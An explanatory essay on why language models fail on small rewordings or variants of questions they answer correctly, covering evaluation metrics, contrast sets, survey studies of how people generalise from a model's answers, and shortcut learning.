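# When language systems fail on small variants of questions they answer correctly: predictability, trust and evaluation

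## The expectation a correct answer creates, and the kinds of small variant

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People mostly judge such a program as they would a new colleague, by asking it a question and guessing from the answer what else it can do. If they see it solve a puzzle, they tend to expect it to solve the next one of the same sort. But a model with a good average score sometimes answers a question correctly and then gets it wrong when someone rewords it, changes a name or adds an irrelevant sentence. Researchers who study these failures want to know how often they happen, whether people can predict where they will happen, and how much trust a correct answer justifies.

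*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the problem with two puzzles. In both, Alice, Bob and Claire are on the same football team and trade positions in pairs during a match. Bob starts as cheerleader, and Alice and Claire trade first. In the first puzzle, Alice starts as fullback and Claire as left winger, and the task is to name Claire's final position. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, answered correctly. In the second, Alice starts as right winger and Claire as striker, and the task is to name Alice's final position. The model answered incorrectly. Survey respondents who saw its correct answer to the first puzzle had become more confident that it would solve the second.

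Both puzzles come from Tracking Shuffled Objects, a task in the BIG-Bench Hard test collection, and follow the same pattern. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a task in which N people each hold one of N things, N swaps follow, and the solver works out who ends up with what. Anyone can do this by keeping a list and exchanging two entries at each swap, and the method is the same whether an entry reads "fullback" or "striker".

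The pair only illustrates the problem, because a single failure could reflect either a systematic weakness or bad luck. Vafa and colleagues also abridge both puzzles after the first trade, so the later trades may differ too. The model is also old. By early 2025, the latest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a puzzle much like the football one, in which people standing in a line change places. It was right 96 to 100% of the time after one to ten swaps.

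### Benchmarks, test items and accuracy

A benchmark is a standard test for models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand for some ability. In GSM8K, for instance, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to answer grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, in which a program gives credit only if the model's answer agrees with the reference answer, the one that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review use exact match at least in part.

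The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, has published a guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide calls each question a test item and each attempt at it a trial. Accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly. The guide advises that summary figures like this are useful for headline comparisons but not sufficient on their own.

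A model can be equally accurate on a set of questions and on reworded versions of them, yet fail on the new versions of some questions it had answered correctly. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in each set. If it fails on the same ten questions both times, it also answers the reworded version of every question it had got right. If the ten failures on the reworded set are all on other questions, it fails on the new version of one in nine of the questions it had got right.

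Two other measures distinguish the cases. Conditional accuracy is the share of variants the model answers correctly among those whose original item it answered correctly, which is 100% in the first case and 89% in the second. All-versions accuracy is the share of items the model gets right in every tested version, which is 90% in the first case and 80% in the second. If accuracy is *a* on the originals and *v* on one variant of each, all-versions accuracy can range from *a* + *v* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *a* and *v*. Dividing it by *a* gives conditional accuracy. If *a* and *v* are both 0.6, conditional accuracy can range from about 33% to 100%. The range is much narrower when the model gets nearly all the originals right. If *a* is 0.95 and *v* is still 0.6, conditional accuracy can range only from about 58% to 63%.

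Adding more questions to a benchmark would not show which variants of a correctly answered question a system will get wrong, because the result would still be an average. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, the score over the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is closer to what a user cares about, but it does not identify those variants either.

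NIST also gives an example of differences that an average score doesn't show. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made of word problems about small tables and the other of logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. On the table task, results were more consistent for each question but differed more between questions. A correct answer to a table question was therefore a better sign that the models would get that question right again.

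### Kinds of small variant

The original item is the question that somebody first saw the model answer. A small variant is an input that a competent person would see as nearly the same task. An answer-preserving variant has the same correct answer as the original, and an answer-changing variant has a different one. The table below shows the kinds of variation that researchers use most often, applied to the original item "Nora has 3 boxes with 4 pens in each. Does she have more than ten pens?", whose correct answer is yes.

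| Kind of variant | Example | What a correct system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Each of Nora's 3 boxes holds 4 pens. Is that over ten pens in all?" | Answer yes again |
| Changed format | The same question with the options (A) No and (B) Yes | Choose B |
| Added irrelevant text | "Nora's brother is 9 years old" before the question | Ignore the brother and answer yes |
| Changed name | Omar in place of Nora | Answer yes again |
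| Changed number | 2 boxes in place of 3 | Redo the sum, get 8, answer no |
| Minimal edit that reverses the answer | "fewer" in place of "more" | Answer no |
| Question that follows from the first | "Can she give eight friends a pen each?" | Answer yes, since more than ten pens will do for eight friends |

Changing the numbers in a question may or may not change the answer. With 5 boxes instead of 3, the sum changes but the answer is still yes. A question that follows logically from the first can also have the same answer or a different one, but logic determines which. For example, anyone who accepts that Nora has more than ten pens must also accept that eight friends can have one each.

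*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned requirements like these into CheckList, a method for testing language software. In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that should not matter, such as adding a typo or changing the city in a complaint to an airline, and checks that the output stays the same. In a directional test, the edit should change the output in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make a program that rates the mood of tweets rate it as happier.

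Neither test needs a reference answer, because the tester compares two outputs with each other. This saves the work of preparing correct answers, but a system can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice. A program that always answered yes would get every yes row of the table right and fail the rows where the answer changes to no. A program that changed its answer after every edit would pass where the answer should change and fail where it should stay the same, so testers need both kinds of variant.

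### Who decides that two questions are alike

The most mechanical way to measure likeness is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A computer can calculate it for millions of pairs, but it is a poor guide to whether two questions have the same answer. The paraphrase in the table changes most of the original wording without changing the answer, while replacing "more" with "fewer" changes one word and reverses the answer.

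Counting shared words is no better. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, only some of which match in meaning. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" share every word but describe trips in opposite directions. The best programs of that time, trained on older collections of sentence pairs, got under 40% of the PAWS pairs right.

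A more refined measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that those with related meanings get similar lists. This measure also misses whether a changed question can still be solved the same way. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds edit each of 279 competition problems in two ways, changing as little text as possible. The original method of solution still works after one edit but no longer works after the other.

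The researchers then searched for each edited problem's original by embedding similarity. A score of 1 would mean that the true original ranked first every time. The simple edits scored 0.995 and the hard edits 0.986. By this measure, both kinds are practically the same question as the original, but only the simple edits can be solved the same way.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) relies on experts to judge what counts as a small variant. It formally defines the neighbourhood of an input *x* as every input *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, where *d* is some measure of distance and ε a small number, but it does not specify *d*. In practice, people who know the test, ideally those who created it, write variants that are similar to the original but "meaningfully different" from it. A collection of such variants is called a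 contrast set. One edit changes "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked", which reverses the order of two events. The paper estimates that about a person-week of work yields around a thousand good variants.

An expert judges how similar two questions are by what each is supposed to test. Ordinary users have no list of what each question tests, and they judge similarity differently. For most pairs of questions picked at random, the people Vafa and colleagues surveyed saw no connection and didn't change their expectations. When they did see a connection, it could be loose. One respondent explained a judgement with "This question is just math, it should know". In another of the published failures, Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly, which people took as a sign that it could do plain arithmetic, but it then failed at the arithmetic. No measure of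 text similarity would count those two questions as similar, and probably no test author would either.

The phrase "a competent person" in the definition of a small variant is a compromise between these views. The definition relies on human judgement rather than text distance, but the person need not have written the test. The two football puzzles count as small variants of each other, even if their later trades differ. The economics question and the arithmetic sum do not, although a correct answer to one still led people to expect a correct answer to the other.

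### A shifted meaning and a harder task

A variant meant to preserve the answer can change it by accident. Suppose somebody rewords "How many people live in Paris?" as "What is the population of the Paris area?" The city has about two million inhabitants and the wider area more than ten million. A model that changes its answer is right, but a tester who scores it against the old reference answer will wrongly record a failure. Testers therefore have to check that the answer stays the same before they label a variant "answer-preserving". Zhang and colleagues had human raters judge their pairs for this reason.

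Most shifts are milder. Ribeiro and colleagues count "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" and the same question beginning "Do you think I can" as duplicates. Strictly speaking, the second asks for an opinion, but nearly everyone would answer both the same way, which seems enough to treat them as duplicates.

Edits that make a task harder are more awkward. In one *MATH-Perturb* problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and ten runs of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and second presenters must be neighbours, as must the second and third. Each run of neighbours has six possible orders, but only the two in which the middle person presents second meet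 the condition, so the probability falls from 1/12 to 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the edited version in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and followed the old solution.

Across the whole set, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% on the simple edits and 78.5% on the hard ones. Some of that drop comes from the added difficulty, which would produce more errors in anyone. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to sticking to the original problem. The simple edits are clearly small variants, but most of the hard edits are better described as small changes of text that create a different task. The round-table problem is a borderline case, because a competent solver notices the new condition and needs one more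 step. Someone without the mathematics might see no difference between the two versions and would expect the model to succeed on both.

Variants that change the numbers need the same care. Bean and colleagues point out that problem writers for AIME, an American competition that bars calculators, choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on those problems would not predict success on versions with large numbers.

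Some variants are harder for a model but not for a person. When Rezaee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the puzzle about people in a line with no swaps, it answered correctly 95% of the time. Adding one swap, which takes a single sentence, lowered its accuracy to 54%, and guessing between the two options would get about 50%. The extra swap is trivial for a person. The puzzle with one swap still counts as a small variant, because if a variant stopped being small whenever a model had trouble with it, no model could ever fail on one.

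### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has searched for because it makes a given model fail. Usually, the searcher keeps the correct answer fixed and alters the input until the model's answer changes. Gardner and colleagues regard contrast sets as nearly the opposite in method. Their experts write the examples without testing them on a model, so that one system's quirks do not shape the test, and they deliberately change the correct answer.

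Two testers using different procedures could arrive at the same answer-preserving paraphrase, but their results would support different conclusions. A tester who tries a thousand rewordings and reports the one the system got wrong has shown that a failure exists, which matters a good deal if an attacker might do the same search. A tester who writes five rewordings before seeing any output can estimate how often that sort of rewording causes failure. This estimate is relevant to a user who happens to phrase a question differently from last time.

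Some tests fall in between. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a program to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but expose wrong answers, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the target. It then tested the paraphrases on much larger models. Among short factual questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single paraphrase produced an error about 10% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 25% of the questions. The second figure is higher because five attempts give more chances to fail than one. Nobody had searched for paraphrases that made GPT-5 fail, but the program had learned to produce the kind of wording that leads models into error, so both rates probably overstate how often a user's own rewording would cause one.

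## Why people generalise from one answer to the next

People's guesses about a model, based on its first answers, affect what they later use it for. Vafa and colleagues account for this in their definition of performance, which depends on both what people choose to ask a model and what it can answer.

Let *x* be a question and *f* a model, so that *f*(*x*) is the model's answer. The function *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A benchmark score is the average of *t* over a fixed set of questions. But users pick their own questions, and their picks depend on what they think of the model. The term *h*(*x*|*f*) stands for the share of their questions to model *f* that are question *x*. Human-deployed performance is the sum, over all questions, of

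*h*(*x*|*f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

In words, it is the share of correct answers among the questions that people actually give the model.

People decide which questions to give a model based on how likely they think it is to answer correctly. Let *b*(*x*|*f*) be a person's initial estimate of the chance that the model answers question *x* correctly. After seeing the model answer a different question, *x′*, the person revises the estimate to *b*(*x*|*x′*, *f*). The rule for this revision is called the human generalization function. For example, someone might give the model a 60% chance of solving the second football puzzle, then raise it to 75% after watching it solve the first. People might then use a simple threshold, giving the model every question for which their estimate is above, say, 90%.

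### A better model that does worse in use

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the definition with two imaginary models. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable calculus. On a fixed test with equal parts of all three subjects, model 1 would score 33% and model 2 67%.

Suppose that a user tries out each model before using it. The user sees that model 1 can only do arithmetic and gives it only arithmetic, so its human-deployed performance is 100%. Model 2 gets an arithmetic question and a multivariable one right, so the user concludes that it can do any maths and gives it all three kinds of question. If they come in equal parts, its human-deployed performance is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1, or 67%. Model 2 can answer everything that model 1 can and more, but it does worse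 in use. It would also have scored 100% if the user had known not to give it single-variable calculus.

The measure is the share of correct answers, not the number. If the user has 100 questions of each kind, model 1 gives 100 right answers and leaves the other 200 questions to the user. Model 2 gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Despite its lower share of correct answers, model 2 is better for the user if a right answer helps more than a wrong one harms.

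A reversal like this is possible for almost any two models. If the stronger model fails at least one question and the weaker one can answer at least one, a user could happen to ask the stronger model only questions it fails and the weaker model only questions it can answer, giving scores of 0% and 100%. This proves very little about real users, because it places no limits on how they choose questions. How often the better model does worse depends on how people actually generalise.

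### What the survey found

Vafa and colleagues surveyed people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The survey questions came from 79 tasks. Of these, 57 were from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on subjects from law to physics, and 22 were from BIG-Bench Hard. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and estimated the chance again. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions.

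Most random pairs did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers searched for pairs that would. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs change beliefs, and after each of seven stages they drew most of the next stage's pairs from its top predictions. This gave 18,480 judgements. A last stage added 492 pairs, each with the majority verdict of at least eight people, for a total of 18,972. Because of this selection, the collection is good evidence of which pairs change beliefs but not of how often beliefs change in ordinary use.

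The researchers then tested how well programs could predict these changes. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a program ranks a random pair of questions where beliefs changed above one where they did not, so guessing scores 0.5. A program given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. BERT, which processed the text of both questions, scored 0.81. People's generalisations therefore depend fairly predictably on the content of the questions.

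The 0.81 is probably inflated. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the top 1% of the earlier predictions and the rest from the bottom 1%, so the test left out the pairs in the middle, which are the hardest to predict.

People change their beliefs about a model more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Over 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average chance of change of 0.46 when the model had got the first question wrong and 0.32 when it had got it right. Both figures may be too high for random pairs, since BERT was trained on pairs chosen to change beliefs, but the survey responses show the same pattern. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour is more likely to change what people expect on a complex chemistry question than a right answer, which makes little difference.

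A respondent can show "no change" and still expect the model to succeed. Someone who gives the model a 95% chance on a question both before and after seeing another answer has not generalised from that answer, but certainly expects success. The survey measures how much one more answer changes people's existing expectations.

### Are larger models more misleading?

The best-known conclusion of the study is that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse in use when mistakes have serious consequences. It is based on a score for how well people's beliefs fit a model's actual answers. If the model gets a question right, the score is *b*, the person's belief that it would. If the model gets it wrong, the score is α(1 − *b*), which is higher the more the person doubted the model. The researchers average this over pairs of questions and divide by the highest possible value, so the result is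 between 0 and 1.

The weight α measures how much a mistake matters. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if the chance of a right answer is above α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% if α is 1, 90% if α is 9 and 99% if α is 99. The table gives each model's scores at these three thresholds, sorted by the score at 50%.

| Model | 50% | 90% | 99% |
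|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous 7B | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranks first by a clear margin at the 50% threshold and is still first at 90%. It ranks last at 99%, but all eight scores at that threshold lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and each is an estimate from 500 pairs of questions, given without a margin of error. The score at 99% almost equals people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. People's estimated belief that the model will answer those questions correctly is a little over 60% for every model in the table, so the best and worst models differ by one or two percentage points.

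GPT-4 also comes last partly because it answers more questions correctly. People see more correct answers and raise their expectations, including for the questions it will fail. This would happen with any strong model. But a user who insists on 99% confidence would not hand over a question on which their belief is 62%, and the score still penalises that belief heavily.

The beliefs are simulated too, since nobody asked respondents about these eight models. BERT predicted whether a belief would change, and the researchers set its new level using averages from the survey. They drew the pairs at random from 16,347 questions, so few pairs can contain small variants of the same question. The table supports the claim that a better model does not automatically produce better-founded expectations, but it is weak evidence that better models do worse in high-stakes use, and it has little bearing on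 what happens when someone rewords a question.

### From hard questions to easy ones

People also expect anyone who can solve hard problems to solve easy ones. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) describe this reasoning as an "ability model". The model assumes that each solver has one level of ability, that each task has one level of difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Test designers use similar models to grade students.

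Suppose a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong solvers get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak solvers get 80% and 15%. If the solver gets a hard question right, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 80%, because strong solvers do so four times as often as weak ones. A right answer to an easy question raises the chance only to 54%. A wrong answer to an easy question lowers it from 50% to 20%, while a wrong answer to a hard one lowers it only to 32%. After one right answer to a hard question, an observer should expect the solver to get the next easy question right 92% of the time.

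Generalising from one answer to the next is sound if questions that are hard for the observer are also hard for the solver. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people assume this of AI without good reason, and they call this assumption human projection. In their model, a person's estimate of how difficult a task is for an AI equals λ times its difficulty for humans plus (1 − λ) times its true difficulty for the AI. If λ is 0, the person judges the difficulty for the AI correctly, and if λ is 1, the person judges the AI as if it were a human.

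They tested this on 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test in maths and science. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults in their sample who got it wrong. ChatGPT, in its August 2023 version, got 82% of the problems right and failed roughly a fifth of them at every level of difficulty. The 911 people who predicted its results expected it to do worse on harder problems, and on average gave it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest correctly and 65% for the hardest.

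People also revised their estimates in line with the ability model. After seeing ChatGPT get a problem right, they raised their estimate for another problem, and the increase was 1.6 points larger for every ten points of difficulty of the first problem. After seeing it fail, they lowered their estimate, and the decrease was 0.8 points smaller for every ten points of difficulty. Both effects were somewhat stronger when a separate group predicted other people's results.

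People expect language models to make the choices humans would make, as well as to find the same questions difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

How hard people find a question is still some guide to whether a model will get it wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and carried out practical edits such as rearranging a schedule. For each task, the researchers chose a measure that matches how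 hard people expect a question to be, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They converted these measures to a common scale, on which a difficulty of 70 means people expect the average person to fail 70% of the time.

The models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose in almost every case, but they also failed some very easy questions. The one exception was GPT-4 on the science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest questions. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers and then fail to add 3913 and 92.

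So people who see a system answer a hard question correctly are usually right to think it is more likely to answer an easier one correctly, but they are wrong to assume that it certainly will. Users also had fewer warnings with the later models, which seldom declined a question or gave a reply that was plainly not an answer. When these models failed, they mostly gave a plausible wrong answer.

ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to human difficulty in one study and increased with it in the other, probably because the studies covered different ranges of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' sums range from one digit to a hundred digits, while a school test covers a much narrower range. If so, human difficulty helps users predict errors when questions differ greatly in difficulty, but helps much less within the narrow range where most small variants fall. A variant is by definition about as hard for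 a person as the original question, so someone who relies on human difficulty will expect the same result on both.

The error rates in Zhou and colleagues' study are out of date. Its newest models are 2023 versions of GPT-4, and the researchers left out systems that use external tools or elaborate reasoning methods. Their question of whether a model has any range of easy tasks that it never fails still has to be answered for each new model.

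### Why the habit works with people

Generalising from one performance to the next works reasonably well with other people, because human abilities tend to be correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests measure quite different things. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes it as one of the best-established findings in psychology.

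A full IQ test usually has 11 to 17 parts, covering such things as memory, basic maths and spatial reasoning. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reviews the human research and reports that a single statistical factor consistently accounts for about half of the variation in people's scores on these parts. Psychologists dispute what that factor is, but an observer can generalise without knowing, because a person who is good at one thing is more likely than average to be good at another.

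Many psychologists arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with specific skills at the bottom, broader groups above them and the general factor at the top. This fits the way people in the survey generalised, from physics to maths but not from a question about a television comedy to arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux similarly suggest that most random pairs changed no beliefs because people see ability in maths as more closely related to ability in physics than to ability in literature.

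Even with people, one right answer is far from a guarantee of others, though it is useful evidence. The positive manifold, the tendency for scores on different mental tests to correlate positively, is a pattern across many tests and many people. *g versus c*, a comparison of research on individual and group intelligence, points out that correlations between single items on intelligence tests are often low, zero or negative.

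Vafa and colleagues compared people and models directly in a small study, using high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. Respondents saw an answer from either a human or a language model, without knowing which, and predicted whether the same source would get another question right. When the source was human, respondents' more confident predictions were right more often, while for models the link between confidence and results was less clear.

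Respondents did not know which source they were judging, so they could not have applied separate assumptions about AI to the models. The same way of generalising worked better for people than for models. However, the comparison covers only two tasks, and 15 people supplied all the human answers.

In the survey, wrong answers from language models changed beliefs more often than right ones. This does not fit what psychologists have found about judgements of people. Brown and Trafimow (2017), in *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect*, describe Reeder and Brewer's 1979 theory that success is strong evidence of ability but failure is only weak evidence of its absence. For example, only a capable player can slam-dunk a basketball, but even Michael Jordan sometimes missed.

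Starting expectations may account for much of this. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 43% of all estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a random human. An estimate of 100% can't rise after a right answer, but it can fall after a wrong one. The difficulty of the task matters too. Failing at something hard, such as a slam dunk, is weak evidence of low ability. Failing a question a child could answer is good evidence of it, provided that the model finds the same things difficult as people do.

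### Have users learned to expect uneven ability?

Researchers now describe language models' abilities as "jagged", meaning that a model can fail tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Most of the evidence above dates from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were still new to many people. Users may have adjusted since, which is why Vafa and colleagues recommended repeating their survey over time.

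*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people initially expected an AI system's performance to vary less from topic to topic than another person's. In January 2023, 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and estimated how well another person or an AI system had done on each set. Without any feedback, they thought that the AI had beaten them by 3.0 questions and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. Feedback mostly corrected these beliefs, but after 16 sets people still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than humans who had performed about equally well.

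Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, looked for the same tendency. Their 240 participants worked on three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial and kept updating their estimate of the assistant's accuracy. For each extra ten points in a participant's estimate at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher.

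Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Participants knew that they were dealing with one system, and its results on one task could well have been evidence of its general quality. They had no way of knowing that the researchers had set the three accuracy levels themselves. The experiment does show that people in 2026 still formed an overall impression of a system and applied it to new tasks.

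Participants were also slow to revise their expectations, typically moving about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, prescribes. For example, suppose someone thinks a system has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and holds that view about as firmly as if it came from four earlier observations. One correct answer should raise the estimate to 60%, but a typical participant's revision would raise it only to 55%. A user who brings a good impression from one task will therefore need to see many failures to discover that the system is weak at the next.

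In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones.

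Average bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen it fail on complex ones (25 cents). The number of failures mattered more, with average bids falling from 27 cents after one failure to 21 after five. In Dreyfuss and Raux's result from late 2023, by contrast, a failure on an easy problem did more damage than one on a hard problem. Further analysis suggested that this earlier pattern might persist among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. That would fit the idea that users learn to expect unevenness, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. A separate questionnaire also gave some evidence against this idea, since failures on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI significantly more than failures on complex ones.

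Experience may not stop people from generalising this way, especially when a system seems human. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people chose 60 times whether to use a human or an AI for a maths problem, and saw the result each time. The AI got 66% right on both easy and hard problems. Humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that the human style of chatbots encourages people to generalise as they would from a human.

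People also form expectations from what they hear about a system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), researchers varied how they described a model's capability to users, and the users' ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. Someone who has heard that a model is brilliant may blame a failure on bad luck.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people do not mind a strange pattern of ability as long as they can see it clearly. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic and can't do much else, yet people readily rely on them. The pattern was also easy to see in the diagram experiment, where the tool failed on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. But with language models, small changes in phrasing or format can turn success into failure in ways that are difficult to predict, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*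 (2026). A user may know that these models are uneven and still have no idea which rewording of a question will produce a wrong answer.

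## When a correct answer is evidence of a general ability

Someone who expects a system to get a reworded question right because it got the original right is relying on an argument like this:

1. The system answered the original item correctly.
2. Correct answers of this kind usually come from an ability that also covers the variant.
3. Nothing marks this answer as an exception.

Therefore, the system will probably answer the variant correctly.

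Anyone who knows the correct answer can check the first premise. The third is harder to check, because a memorised answer or a lucky guess looks the same as one the system worked out. But most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

There is good support for treating a person's correct answers as evidence of a general ability. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) imagine a tutor who concludes from a student's good test results that the student understands arithmetic. If the student then did no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor would suspect cheating, or realise that the student had memorised the answers to reused questions. Such surprises are uncommon, which is why exams are useful. But exams favour people who are good at exams, as MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* points out.

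It is uncertain whether a language model's correct answer reflects a general ability. A model has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it has more ways than a student to answer correctly without the ability the question is meant to test.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a system either has a general ability or relies on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the usual test items without that ability. With the ability, it would get 95% of both the original questions and their variants right, compared with 60% of the originals and 30% of the variants with the shortcut.

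Suppose that of 1,000 adults doing simple arithmetic, 950 have the general ability and 50 use a shortcut. About 903 of the 950 will answer the original correctly, as will 30 of the 50. Someone who answers correctly therefore has a 97% chance of having the ability and a 93% chance of answering the variant correctly (0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 30%).

If only 500 of 1,000 systems have the general ability, 475 of those and 300 of the others will answer the original question correctly. A correct answer then raises the chance that a system has the ability from 50% to just 61%, and a system that gives one has a 70% chance of answering the variant correctly.

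Most of the confidence in the adults was there before they answered anything, when their expected success rate on the variant was already 92%. An observer who is equally confident about a language model after one correct answer is mostly applying an assumption about people to the model.

A correct answer to a variant is stronger evidence of a general ability than a second correct answer to a question of the original type. Starting again from 50%, and assuming that a system's answers are independent once its method is fixed, a second correct answer to the original type raises expected success on a variant from 70% to 76%. A correct answer to a variant instead raises expected success on the next variant to 84%, because the shortcut seldom produces correct answers to variants.

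### Shortcuts

A simple rule sometimes fits a model's training examples as well as the proper one does. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a puzzle about a tree and a roof, in which the solver must work out which one "it" refers to. The puzzle is meant to test common sense, because replacing "repaired" with "removed" changes the answer. But texts mention repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so a model can get the answer from word associations alone. Older test collections contain many similar clues that their writers left by accident.

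A shortcut can also work well until conditions change. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi journeys. The model gave usable directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its internal state had flyovers and connections that do not exist. When they added closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. Someone who had seen only its ordinary directions would have had no reason to expect this.

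In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a shortcut based on grammar. "Where is Paris located?" follows the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. If most training questions with this pattern ask about countries, a model may learn to name a country whenever it meets the pattern, whatever the words mean. In the paper's main illustration, a model asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still answers "France".

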